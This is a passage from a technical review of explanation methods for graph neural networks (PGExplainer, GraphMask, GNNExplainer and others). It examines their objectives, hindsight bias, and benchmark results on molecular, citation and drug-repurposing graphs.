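GNNExplainer's objective favours the mask that raises the probability to 0.98, even if that mask does so by dropping evidence against the prediction. PGExplainer's formula has its minimum at the original probability of 0.90, so it favours masks that reproduce the original confidence.

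Training then proceeds as follows:

1. PGExplainer runs the target model on every training graph and stores the node vectors and predictions.
2. The MLP computes w for every edge.
3. PGExplainer draws the noise, calculates the weights and runs the target model on the weighted graph.
4. It adds penalties on size and entropy like those in GNNExplainer and works backwards through the target model to the MLP. It then adjusts the MLP and returns to step 2.

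The target model's weights stay fixed while the explainer trains. Luo and colleagues made 30 passes over the training graphs. When they varied the penalties on the artificial datasets, PGExplainer remained competitive with no penalties at all, except on BA-Community, which combines two BA-Shapes graphs and adds node features.

To explain a new graph, PGExplainer runs the target model once, computes w for each edge and keeps the edges with the highest values. It doesn't score node features.

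The MLP's only input for an edge is these node vectors, so two edges with identical vectors at their ends always get the same w. In the previous section, GNNExplainer's random starting values determined which of two redundant groups it kept. PGExplainer has to rank the groups equally if they are identical and have identical surroundings. If one is NO2 and the other NH2, their vectors differ, and the MLP could still learn to keep one and drop the other in every molecule, which could be just as wrong as GNNExplainer's random choice.

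### The cost of an explanation

Once trained, PGExplainer explains a prediction in time that grows with E, the number of edges in the graph. GNNExplainer's time grows with T × E, where T is the number of rounds of optimisation it runs for each prediction. In their own tests, Luo and colleagues found PGExplainer up to 108 times faster, but they counted GNNExplainer's optimisation time and left out PGExplainer's training time.

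The estimated saving is smaller when measured in runs of the target model. Training PGExplainer for 30 passes over all 4,337 molecules in MUTAG, with one random draw per graph, takes about 130,000 runs. GNNExplainer needs at least 433,700 runs to explain the same molecules, roughly three times as many. PGExplainer saves much more if it can learn from a few graphs and then explain many. Training it for 30 passes over 30 molecules takes 900 runs, as many as GNNExplainer uses for nine explanations.

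Luo and colleagues trained PGExplainer on sets of 1 to 5 and 30 cases. With a single training case, it is a per-instance explainer. Agreement with the planted answers improved and varied less with more cases, but a few were enough for fairly good results. Luo and colleagues give this as their reason for ignoring the training time.

### Edges that act together

Like GNNExplainer, PGExplainer assumes that each edge is present or absent independently of the others. The probability of a subgraph is then the product of the probabilities for its edges, so 14 numbers, one per bond, determine the probability of every possible selection of nitrobenzene's bonds.

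The independence assumption limits which explanations the explainer can express. If the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds each have a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the subgraphs contain both, a quarter contain neither, and half contain only one. No two independent probabilities can produce "both or neither, with equal chances". This matters less when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because then nearly all the random subgraphs are the same.

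Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* that PGExplainer, GraphMask and similar methods judge importance by perturbing individual edges, and so overlook the combined effects of edges. In their example, a whole nitro group contributes more to a prediction than its bonds do separately.

This criticism fits occlusion, which deletes one edge at a time, better than it fits PGExplainer, which changes all the edge weights in the same run of the target model. If a score is a1 × a2, so that both edges are needed, the derivative for the first edge equals the weight of the second. Raising a1 by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score when a2 is 0.9, but only 0.01 when a2 is 0.1. The MLP can therefore learn to keep both edges. The criticism does apply to PGExplainer's output, a list of separate scores that doesn't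 show which edges depend on each other.

Luo and colleagues proposed an optional penalty that encourages PGExplainer to keep or drop neighbouring edges together. For two edges that share a node and have weights e1 and e2, it is

−[(1 − e1) × log(1 − e2) + e1 × log e2].

Two edge weights of 0.9 give a penalty of 0.33, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 2.08. PGExplainer sometimes picked disconnected edges on a noisy version of BA-Shapes, and adding the penalty led it to pick a connected subgraph. However, the penalty builds in the expectation that explanations are connected, and a target model may rely on two groups of atoms at opposite ends of a molecule.

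Chen and colleagues' method, SeeExplainer, explains predictions without training a second network. It first groups the nodes, starting from those with the most connections and assigning each remaining node to one of them. It then splits the groups according to how many edges they have per node. Next, it deletes each group, and each edge between groups, and records how much the target model's output falls. The explanation consists of the groups and edges whose removal has a larger effect than removing an average single edge.

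Chen and colleagues measured the difference Fid+ − Fid−, in percentage points, at sparsities from 0.5 to 0.9. For one type of GNN trained on the 4,337 mutagenicity molecules, SeeExplainer averaged 78.6, PGExplainer 7.8 and GNNExplainer 5.5. They did not include GraphMask in the comparison.

Part of this gap may come from the size of the explanations. SeeExplainer's score hardly changed across sparsity levels, which suggests that it kept the same subgraph while the other explainers had to keep smaller ones. SeeExplainer also forms its groups from the graph alone, without running the target model, so it can miss parts that the model combines if they lie in different groups.

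### A gate for every message

GraphMask appeared in the same year as PGExplainer, in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020). It was designed for GNNs that process language, where the nodes may be words in a sentence or mentions of a person in several documents. PGExplainer gives an edge the same weight in every layer of the target model, whereas GraphMask makes a separate decision for each edge in each layer, so it can find that a connection matters in the first layer but not in the third.

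For each message m from node u to node v, a small network g computes a gate z:

z = g(h(u), h(v), m),

where h(u) and h(v) are the two nodes' vectors as they enter that layer. A gate of 1 lets the message through and a gate of 0 blocks it. GraphMask then replaces the message with

z × m + (1 − z) × b,

where b is a baseline message that GraphMask learns for each layer.

GraphMask replaces each blocked message with the baseline b, which is trained to disturb the output as little as possible, instead of setting the message to zero or deleting its edge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues keep the number of messages the same because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable on nodes with few. Some edges may therefore matter only because they add to the number of messages. If GraphMask marks an edge as superfluous, its message can be replaced, but deleting the edge may still change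 the prediction.

To explain a prediction, GraphMask first runs the original model and records all node vectors and messages. It computes the gates from this record and then runs the model again with the gated messages, so changes in the first layer carry over into later ones.

### Counting gates and limiting the damage

GNNExplainer penalises the sum of the edge weights, so a weight of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the penalty. But later layers can amplify a weak message, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that any gate above 0 can let information through. GraphMask therefore uses an L0 penalty, which counts the gates that are not exactly 0. Two gates at 0.5 have the same sum as one at 1 and one at 0, but the first pair has an L0 penalty of 2 and the second has a penalty of 1.

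A count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so during training GraphMask draws random gates, much as PGExplainer does. It stretches each random value to a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, with a range from −0.1 to 1.1, a value of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. Many gates are then exactly 0, and the penalty can use each gate's probability of being non-zero, which changes smoothly.

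The size penalty also needs a counterweight, or GraphMask would close every gate. GNNExplainer fixes a price per unit of edge weight in advance. GraphMask sets a limit β on how far the model's output may move:

minimise the number of open gates, subject to D(original output, masked output) ≤ β.

D is a measure of the difference between two outputs, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues choose it to suit the task. During training, GraphMask minimises

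number of open gates + λ × (D − β),

and adjusts λ as it goes. While D is above the limit, λ rises and changing the output becomes more expensive. Once D is below the limit, λ falls and more gates can close. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used β = 0.03 for all their tasks.

A user can understand a limit on output change more easily than a penalty per edge. However, the formula sums D − β over the whole training set with a single λ, so the output for one graph can change by more than the limit if the outputs for other graphs change by less. Schlichtkrull and colleagues treat blocked messages as superfluous only if the prediction stays the same, which a user has to check for each graph.

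### Hindsight bias

A per-instance explainer searches for a mask after the target model's answer is known, so it can discard edges the model used if a smaller set happens to produce the same answer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. GNNExplainer's treatment of the two redundant groups is a simple example.

They argue that GraphMask avoids hindsight bias for two reasons. First, they use the same network g for all predictions, training it on one set of graphs and applying it to others, so g cannot exploit the peculiarities of a single case. Second, g receives only what the target model has when it computes the message, so g has no access to later layers or to the prediction.

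One example is a model that decides whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. A gate that receives only one edge's message and the vectors at its ends has no information about which colour is more common, so it cannot identify surplus black edges. Dropping black edges in general would change many answers in the training set, so g has to keep the edges of both colours to stay within the limit.

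The argument is strongest for the early layers. In a three-layer GNN, the node vectors that enter the last layer already contain information from two steps away, which may be enough to work out the answer. PGExplainer shares one network across predictions, but its MLP reads the final node vectors, from which the target model computes its prediction, so its choice of edges could depend on the answer.

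### The coloured-edge test

Schlichtkrull and colleagues built the counting task to test the argument. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 outer nodes, each joined to the centre by a coloured edge. A query names two colours, and a one-layer GNN has to decide whether the first is more common than the second. The trained GNN classified every example correctly. The researchers concluded that it must count all edges of the two named colours, and took those edges as the correct explanation.

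In a graph with four black, two blue and three red edges, the answer to "more black than blue?" is yes. A single black edge is enough to reproduce that answer, because one is more than zero. Keeping only that edge gives a precision of 100%, since the edge is relevant, but a recall of 1/6, or 16.7%, since the other five black and blue edges are missing. When the answer is no, a mask can drop every edge without changing the answer, because zero is not more than zero.

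The test compared GraphMask with four other methods. Erasure search looks for the largest set of edges that can be removed without changing the prediction. The information bottleneck, which the researchers adapted from image recognition, replaces parts of the messages with noise. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. All values are percentages.

| Method | Shares one network across graphs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
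|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | No | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | No | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, unshared | No | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | Yes | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | No (nothing to train) | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, shared | Yes | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of GraphMask. The unshared version, which optimises each gate separately for the graph it is explaining, has an F1 of 41.2, compared with 99.4 for the shared version. Sharing a network is not enough by itself. The information bottleneck also used one network for all graphs and gave it no access to later layers, but its F1 was only 52.6.

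Integrated gradients did far better than the per-instance masks, although it involves no training. This fits the example of the two redundant groups, where it assigned importance to both. Its remaining errors came largely from turning scores into a yes-or-no selection. The researchers used separate validation data to choose one threshold for all graphs, but the scores varied greatly with the number of edges. A measure that needs no threshold, such as AUC, might have put integrated gradients closer to GraphMask.

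Because the researchers know what the model has to count, a toy task like this can show that hindsight bias exists and how it arises, but not how often it occurs in real models. Counting tasks also contain a lot of redundancy, so a per-instance mask can discard many edges. Since the GNN had only one layer, the test provides little evidence about the benefit of withholding later layers from the gates.

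Whether the result is correct also depends on what the user wants to know. One black edge correctly shows which edges are enough to produce the answer, but it is wrong as an account of what the model counted. Schlichtkrull and colleagues set out to measure faithfulness in this second sense.

### GraphMask on language models built with GNNs

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then applied GraphMask to a three-layer GNN that answers questions by linking mentions of people, places and things across documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and the model's accuracy fell by 0.4%. Nobody knows the correct explanation for such a model, so the researchers compared where the methods found important edges.

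Of the edges that the shared version of GraphMask kept, 51.6% were in the bottom layer and 19.6% were in the top layer. For the unshared version, the figures were 0.4% and 91.0%. GNNExplainer and integrated gradients also assigned only 4.3% and 11.3% of their total scores, respectively, to the bottom layer. But dropping the bottom layer's edges reduced accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer.

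This result supports the shared version on a real model with a multi-layer GNN. The evidence is coarse, because dropping a whole layer is a drastic change and doesn't test whether GraphMask chose the right edges within that layer. Integrated gradients scored low for a known reason apart from hindsight. On the path from the baseline to the full graph, weakened edges in the upper layers also weaken the gradients that reach the lower layers, so the method underestimates the importance of information that travels a long way.

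Running one explainer over a whole dataset also reveals patterns in how a model uses its input. An earlier study removed the edges that connect different expressions for the same thing, such as a name and a pronoun, and concluded that they helped only marginally. GraphMask kept some of these edges, and only 2.3% of those duplicated a connection between mentions with matching text, compared with 32.4% across the whole dataset. Schlichtkrull and colleagues infer that the model uses these edges for harder cases in which the text doesn't match.

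A second model, which identifies who did what to whom in a sentence, already had its own gate on each message. These gates evidently scaled the messages without indicating which ones the model needed. When the researchers dropped the messages with the lowest gate values, which removed 42% of the edges, the model's F1 score fell by 16.1%. GraphMask removed 96% of the messages and lowered the score by only 0.62%.

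### Later variants

Several later explainers also use a shared network but change what it outputs or how it learns. Gem, OrphicX and PAGE all use a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph's nodes into short vectors and reconstructs the edges from them. *PAGE* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the three differ.

Gem creates its own training examples by perturbing the edges of a graph, measuring how each one affects the target model's error and assembling the important ones into a subgraph. The autoencoder then learns to output such subgraphs directly. Qiu and colleagues object that creating the examples this way again assumes that edges are independent.

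OrphicX looks for the part of the compressed vectors that influences the target model's prediction and reconstructs a subgraph from that part alone, rather than scoring single edges. To keep the calculation manageable, it estimates the influence from only five nodes per graph, whatever the graph's size. Qiu and colleagues found that removing the influence term from OrphicX's loss made little difference to its performance.

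PAGE replaces this sampling with another network, a discriminator, which learns to predict the target model's output from part of the compressed vectors. PAGE then freezes the discriminator and uses it to train the autoencoder further. PAGE also steers the explanation towards including half of the graph's edges, or seven of nitrobenzene's 14 bonds. PAGE reports that this method is faster, but the explanation now depends on two trained components besides the target model, and an error in the discriminator can distort the autoencoder's training.

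### TxGNN and its study with clinicians

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) applies GraphMask to TxGNN, a GNN that suggests new uses for existing drugs. TxGNN works on a knowledge graph whose nodes are 17,080 diseases, 7,957 drugs and many genes, proteins and symptoms, and whose edges are known relationships between them. For a given disease and drug, it predicts how likely the drug is to help or harm. Later models such as *CellAwareGNN*, which adds single-cell data, build on this work.

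TxGNN's explainer uses GraphMask to give every edge a score between 0 and 1. A visual tool then displays high-scoring edges as paths from the disease to the drug. For example, TxGNN predicted that amyl nitrite might treat a rare disorder of water balance. The path runs from the disorder to the gene AVPR2, then to congestive heart failure, then to the gene NPR1, which the drug targets. A doctor can check each step against the medical literature.

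Huang and colleagues tested the scores by removing edges and measuring how well TxGNN still predicted known drug–disease pairs. They used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect model. The AUPRC was 0.890 on the full graph and 0.886 with only the edges that scored above 0.5, which were on average 14.9% of the total. It fell to 0.628 with only the remaining 85.1%.

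They conclude that the explanations accurately reflect TxGNN's internal reasoning, but these figures can't establish that. The figures show that the selected edges are enough for good predictions and that the other edges work poorly in their place. TxGNN may still have used some of the discarded edges, as the model in the coloured-edge test did. The TxGNN test also compares predictions with known medical facts instead of with TxGNN's original outputs, so it could miss changes in individual predictions that cancel out overall.

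In a separate study, five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. The study compared TxGNN's explanations with a baseline that had none:

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct judgements | 0.542 | 0.792 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.375 | 3.542 |
| Time per prediction | 18.4 seconds | 58.3 seconds |

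Huang and colleagues report the first difference as a 46% improvement in accuracy (P = 0.044). However, a participant who agreed with all 16 predictions would have been right in 12 cases, a score of 0.75. The overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the explanations helped participants tell correct predictions from incorrect ones or mainly made them more willing to agree. Only four predictions were incorrect, so the study also provides little evidence on whether an explanation can lead experts to accept an incorrect prediction.

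After the study, 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. These results concern how plausible the explanations are to people with medical training, not how faithful they are to TxGNN.

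## How learned explainers and gradient methods compare in tests

Yuan and colleagues' first claim was that learned explainers capture a model's behaviour better than gradient methods do. Published tests do not support this as a general rule. In a 2020 test, PGExplainer was better than two simple gradient methods at finding planted motifs. In later comparisons, gradient methods did better than GNNExplainer at ranking the edges behind a predicted link and at finding the atoms that determine a molecule's class. PGExplainer had a small lead at finding the important bonds for some target models.

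### The motif tests of 2020

Luo and colleagues compared PGExplainer with GNNExplainer, two gradient methods and attention weights on six datasets. Four datasets involved predictions about nodes, and the other two, BA-2motifs and MUTAG, involved predictions about whole graphs. One gradient method takes the derivative of the GNN's loss with respect to each edge. The other scores the nodes and gives each edge the average score of its two ends, which blurs the result. For example, if nitrobenzene's nitrogen atom scores 1 and every other atom scores 0, all three of the nitrogen's bonds get 0.5, including the carbon–nitrogen bond outside the NO2 group. The attention weights came from a separately trained GNN with attention layers, so they describe a different model from the one being explained.

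PGExplainer had the highest AUC on all six datasets. Its largest relative gains over the best competing method were 13.0% for node predictions and 24.7% for whole-graph predictions. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the best competitor scored at most 1/1.247, or 0.80, on the dataset with the 24.7% gain. Luo and colleagues credit the shared explainer network, which they say gives PGExplainer a global view of the GNN. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2020 called the results strong but asked Luo and colleagues to make them reproducible and to stop describing the explanations as global.

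The comparison left out integrated gradients, so its results are little evidence of how that method performs. PGExplainer also has settings that a plain gradient lacks, and Luo and colleagues got some higher scores in a separate experiment when they tuned these settings on validation data.

The target models also made mistakes. The GNN for MUTAG classified 87% of the test molecules correctly. If it misclassifies a mutagenic molecule as harmless, the NO2 group is unlikely to be the reason, but an explainer that highlights the group still gets a high AUC.

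### Learned explainers on citation networks

Two years later, Li and colleagues tested GraphMask, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on citation networks, where nodes are scientific papers and edges are citations. The target models predicted each paper's subject. Nobody knows which citations a correct explanation should contain, so the researchers measured how the target model's output changed. They used three types of GNN: a graph convolutional network (GCN); a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; and GCNII, a GCN variant that can have many more layers.

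The table gives their results for Cora, one of the networks, averaged over sparsities from 0.5 to 0.95. Fidelity here means Fid+. The accuracy change compares the model's accuracy on the selected edges alone with its accuracy on the full graph.

| Explainer | GCN fidelity | GCN accuracy change | GAT fidelity | GAT accuracy change | GCNII fidelity | GCNII accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
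| GraphMask | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.60 | −0.16 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.39 | −0.27 | 0.45 | −0.22 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| PGExplainer | 0.22 | −0.48 | 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

PGExplainer had beaten GNNExplainer on every dataset in its own paper, but here it did worse than GNNExplainer on the GCN and the GAT. The GCN's accuracy fell by 48 percentage points when it was given only the edges PGExplainer selected. GraphMask did best overall, but GNNExplainer had higher fidelity on the GAT. On GCNII, which had 64 layers for Cora, GraphMask's selection lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, while the other two methods' selections left it almost unchanged.

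Li and colleagues also introduced a measure called explanation confidence:

EC = 1 − |p(G) − p(explanation subgraph alone)| / p(G).

If the probability is 0.90 for the full graph and 0.84 for the subgraph, EC is 1 − 0.06/0.90 = 0.93. For each prediction, they found the highest sparsity at which EC still reached a given level, from 0.50 to 0.95. A better explainer reaches the same level with fewer edges. EC can be negative when the subgraph makes the model much more confident, although they state that it always lies between 0 and 1. For example, a rise from 0.40 to 0.90 gives 1 − 0.50/0.40 = −0.25.

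GraphMask did best on this measure too. Li and colleagues attribute its lead to deciding separately for each layer which edges to keep. In a two-layer GCN, an edge between two of a node's more distant neighbours can affect that node's prediction through the first layer but not the second. GraphMask can drop such an edge from the second layer alone.

GraphMask did better when the researchers trained it on single cases than on the whole dataset, while the choice made little difference for PGExplainer. In the coloured-edge test, however, sharing one network greatly improved GraphMask's results. The two tests favour different kinds of explanation. In the example with four black, two blue and three red edges, keeping one black edge gives the same answer with a sparsity of 1 − 1/9 = 0.89, while keeping all six edges that the model counts gives a sparsity of only 0.33. A measure that favours the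 smallest selection with nearly the same output therefore favours the explanation with hindsight bias. This may not fully explain the difference, and Li and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

Their study includes no gradient method, so it can't settle the claim about gradients. It does show that learned explainers differ too much for one of them to represent the rest.

### The edges behind a predicted link

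In link prediction, a model predicts whether two nodes should be connected, for example whether two drugs interact. *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Borile, Perotti and Panisson, 2023) compared GNNExplainer with integrated gradients and with two methods that pass scores backwards through the network, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation.

The comparison begins with a model simple enough to check by hand. Node a has three neighbours, x, y and z, and node b has none. The model adds the average of a node's neighbours' features to its own features, then scores a possible link by the cosine similarity of the two nodes' resulting vectors. The features are (0.5, 0.5) for a and z, (1, 0) for b and x, and (0, 1) for y. The score for a link between a and b is 0.71. Removing the edge from a to x lowers it to 0.51, removing the edge to y raises it to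 0.86, and removing the edge to z leaves it unchanged. Integrated gradients gives x's edge a positive value and y's edge a negative one. GNNExplainer's mask has no negative values, so it can't mark y's edge as evidence against the link.

For real networks, Borile and colleagues measured how well each explainer ranks the edges. In their insertion test, they start with no edges, add them in the explainer's order of importance, and record the model's output after each step. In the example above, adding the edges in the order x, z, y changes the output from 0.71 to 0.95, then 0.86, then 0.71. The order x, y, z gives 0.95, 0.71 and 0.71, so an explainer does better on this test if it ranks opposing edges last.

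The test compares the resulting curve with the curve for a random order. If the explainer's curve lies entirely above the random one, its score is the area between the two curves divided by the total area above the random curve. For example, if the area under the explainer's curve is 0.9 and the area under the random curve is 0.6, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A perfect explainer scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one that does worse than random scores below 0. The deletion test removes the most important edges first and gives a higher score when the output falls faster. The median scores below are for a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN in which each node adds up its neighbours' vectors.

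| Network | Insertion, GNNExplainer | Insertion, integrated gradients | Deletion, GNNExplainer | Deletion, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| PubMed (citations) | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Drug interactions | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Integrated gradients also did best when the researchers inserted or deleted node features instead of edges. On edges, deconvolution came close to integrated gradients, while layer-wise relevance propagation often did no better than a random order. Borile and colleagues say the strong results for integrated gradients agree with earlier findings for node and graph classification, including those of Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021).

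These results are evidence against the first claim on its own terms, because both tests run the target model and neither uses a planted answer. However, insertion suits integrated gradients, just as Fid− suits a learned explainer, because the test and the method both usually go from an empty graph to the full one. GNNExplainer's objective doesn't require a correct order among the edges it keeps. Borile and colleagues also found that GNNExplainer's output depends strongly on its settings. They didn't test a shared explainer, so the results don't apply to PGExplainer or GraphMask.

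The target model mattered at least as much as the explainer. On Cora, a second type of GNN predicted links about as well as the GIN, but no explainer ranked its edges much better than random. Borile and colleagues infer that this GNN relied mainly on the papers' own features. In another experiment, they changed only the last step of a model, from an inner product to cosine similarity, and the explanations became much worse. Cosine similarity can rise when a mask hides information, because the two nodes then look more alike. In that case, GNNExplainer rated no edge or feature as important.

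### Atoms and bonds in 50,000 molecules

A more recent test covers learned explainers and gradient methods on the same molecules. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) uses 50,000 drug-like molecules from the public database ChEMBL and sets seven yes-or-no tasks. Three are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogens such as chlorine. Another is to detect indole, a benzene ring fused to a pyrrole ring, and a fifth is to detect PAINS, a list of 480 patterns that cause false positives in laboratory screening. The last two are to determine whether the molecule has more than four rings, and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms. An explicit rule determines each label, so it also determines which atoms and bonds belong in the correct explanation.

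The GIN was the most accurate target model. Its F1 weighted by class size was above 92% on every task, but its F1 with both classes counted equally was only 70% for large rings. The table gives each explainer's AUC for the pattern's atoms and bonds, averaged over tasks. The bond averages exclude the three single-atom tasks.

| Explainer | AUC, atoms | AUC, bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.85 | 0.67 |
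| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| PGExplainer | not applicable | 0.72 |

Gradient methods are clearly better than masks at picking out the relevant atoms. Proszewska and colleagues had expected masks to struggle, because masks are trained to preserve the prediction rather than to locate the pattern. Suppose a molecule has two chlorine atoms and 18 others. One chlorine is enough for the answer "contains a halogen", so a mask may keep that one and give the other 19 atoms equal low weights. Its AUC is then only (18 + 9)/36 = 0.75, even though it kept a sufficient atom, because the second chlorine ties with the 18 other atoms and each tie counts as half.

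Proszewska and colleagues tested six target models whose accuracy varied widely. GraphMask's AUC was 0.66 for atoms in all six and 0.54 or 0.55 for bonds, while GNNExplainer's AUC for atoms ranged from 0.63 to 0.76. Oddly, GraphMask's scores apparently depended little on the model being explained. The cause could be the implementation or the training, so the figures are weak evidence against the method itself.

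Two other explainers, SubgraphX and PGMExplainer, scored between the families, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.76 for atoms. SubgraphX searches through many possible subgraphs, and PGMExplainer perturbs the input and fits a small statistical model to the results. Li and colleagues had left both out of their study because neither scales to large graphs.

### Molecules without the pattern

AUC can't score a molecule without boron, because the correct explanation is empty. Such molecules make up 97.8% of the molecules in the boron task. Proszewska and colleagues argue that an explainer should treat all parts of such a molecule alike, so they check its scores for outliers. They allow scores to fall outside the range of the middle half by up to 1.5 times its width. If the middle half lies between 0.2 and 0.4, for example, the allowed range is −0.1 to 0.7, and a single atom with a score of 0.8 makes the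 explanation fail.

On atoms, GNNExplainer passed this test for 68% of the GIN's pattern-free molecules, the plain gradient for 51% and integrated gradients for 39%. On bonds, GNNExplainer passed for 56%, the gradient methods for 30% to 39%, and PGExplainer for 2%. PGExplainer, which was the best at finding the pattern's bonds, thus almost always singled out some bonds in molecules without the pattern.

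Doubling the margin to 3 times the width raised the gradient methods' scores on bonds to between 77% and 88%, but PGExplainer's only to 3%. The gradient methods' failures were therefore mostly mild outliers, while PGExplainer's were extreme. This may be because PGExplainer's shared network learns to mark certain kinds of bond and keeps marking them in molecules where they play no part.

An explanation can fail the test and still be faithful to the model. Proszewska and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' failures to the GIN's output being more sensitive to some atoms than to others, even when none is relevant to the task. A gradient that reflects this uneven sensitivity describes the GIN correctly. It still counts as an error because the test is based on the rule behind the labels, which the GIN may not apply evenly to every atom.

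### When the model takes another route

High accuracy does not prove that a target model has learned the planted rule. On BA-2motifs, a GNN could classify every graph correctly by detecting houses and assigning all other graphs to the ring class. On ring graphs, an explainer that outlined the ring would then get a perfect AUC even though the GNN did not use the ring, while a faithful explainer would get a low score because it would not highlight the ring.

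Proszewska and colleagues checked their GIN by replacing the atoms of each pattern with carbon while keeping the original labels. The F1 fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, so the GIN depends on something in these patterns. But eight of indole's nine ring atoms are already carbon, so the replacement changes only the nitrogen and can't show whether the GIN uses the benzene ring. For PAINS, the F1 fell from 94.0% to 39.6%, which suggests that the GIN often reached the same answer without the original atoms.

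They also tested the GIN on artificial molecules made of random combinations of atoms, half of which contained the pattern it had to recognise. It recognised boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole in 99% to 100% of cases. This is better evidence that it learned these four rules, because chance associations between the pattern and the rest of a drug-like molecule would not help it here. They did not include the PAINS and ring tasks in this test.

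The most direct check uses Shapley values, which average the effect of removing an atom over all sets of other atoms. Most explainers that use Shapley values estimate them from samples. For small molecules, Proszewska and colleagues calculated the exact values by running the GIN on every subset of atoms. They then measured how well the atoms ranked most important by these values matched the planted answer.

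| Task | Molecules | AUC of exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Boron, phosphorus, halogens | 87 to 100 per task | 1.00 |
| Indole | 78 | 0.98 |
| PAINS | 100 | 0.77 |
| Large rings | 22 | 0.76 |

These calculations contain no sampling or training error, so the low values for PAINS and large rings come from how the GIN responds to deleted atoms. For one PAINS molecule the AUC was 0.10, which means the GIN depended more on atoms outside the pattern than on those within it. But most of the atom subsets used in the calculations are not real molecules, and the GIN may respond to them in unusual ways.

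The comparison makes the explainers' scores on these tasks hard to interpret. Over all test molecules with a PAINS pattern, the plain gradient had an AUC of 0.79 for atoms and GNNExplainer had 0.63. If even an exact account of the GIN's responses scores only about 0.77, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful explanation, and GNNExplainer's low score may be partly due to the GIN. The boron, phosphorus, halogen and indole tasks are more reliable for comparing explainers, because the GIN's behaviour on them nearly matches the planted answer.

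Leaving out wrong predictions does not solve the problem. When Proszewska and colleagues scored only the molecules that the GIN classified correctly, nearly all atom scores changed by 0.06 or less. A model can reach the right answer in a way that the rule's author did not intend.

### Conditions that favour each family

Results from the other five target models in B-XAIC show which of these findings depend on the GIN. Of all six models, three are ordinary GNNs and three use ProtGNN, which classifies a graph by comparing it with typical examples it has learned. For each model, the table compares the AUC of the best gradient method with that of GNNExplainer on atoms and PGExplainer on bonds.

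| Target model | Atoms, best gradient | Atoms, GNNExplainer | Bonds, best gradient | Bonds, PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GCN | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GAT | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ProtGNN with GIN | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| ProtGNN with GCN | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ProtGNN with GAT | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The comparison slightly favors gradient methods because it uses the best of five, chosen after seeing the results. But their lead on atoms is large and holds for all six models. PGExplainer's lead on bonds is at most 0.03 and disappears with ProtGNN.

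On present evidence, gradient methods are better for ranking atoms, features or edges by their contribution and for finding evidence against a prediction. Integrated gradients has the strongest results on link prediction and needs no training. PGExplainer is a reasonable choice for finding a connected pattern of bonds in an ordinary GNN, provided the user already has reason to think there is one.

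The case for learned explainers is strongest when the user wants a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the output, since they optimise for this directly. GraphMask's results on citation networks support this, but only a comparison with integrated gradients at equal sparsity could show whether training gives it an advantage there. The coloured-edge test included both GraphMask and integrated gradients, and the shared version of GraphMask did better, though on a one-layer model built for the test.

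## What re-running the model can check

Integrated gradients has nothing to train, so a user who doubts its scores can check the formula. PGExplainer and GraphMask each train a second network to explain the target model, and that network's selections need explaining too. One defence of these methods is that anyone can test a selection by running the target model on it, but this depends on what the model's output means when its input is only part of a graph.

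### One black box explaining another

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practices in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, and that researchers should instead design models that are interpretable from the start. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarizes her proposal, anyone who deploys a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives would have to prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

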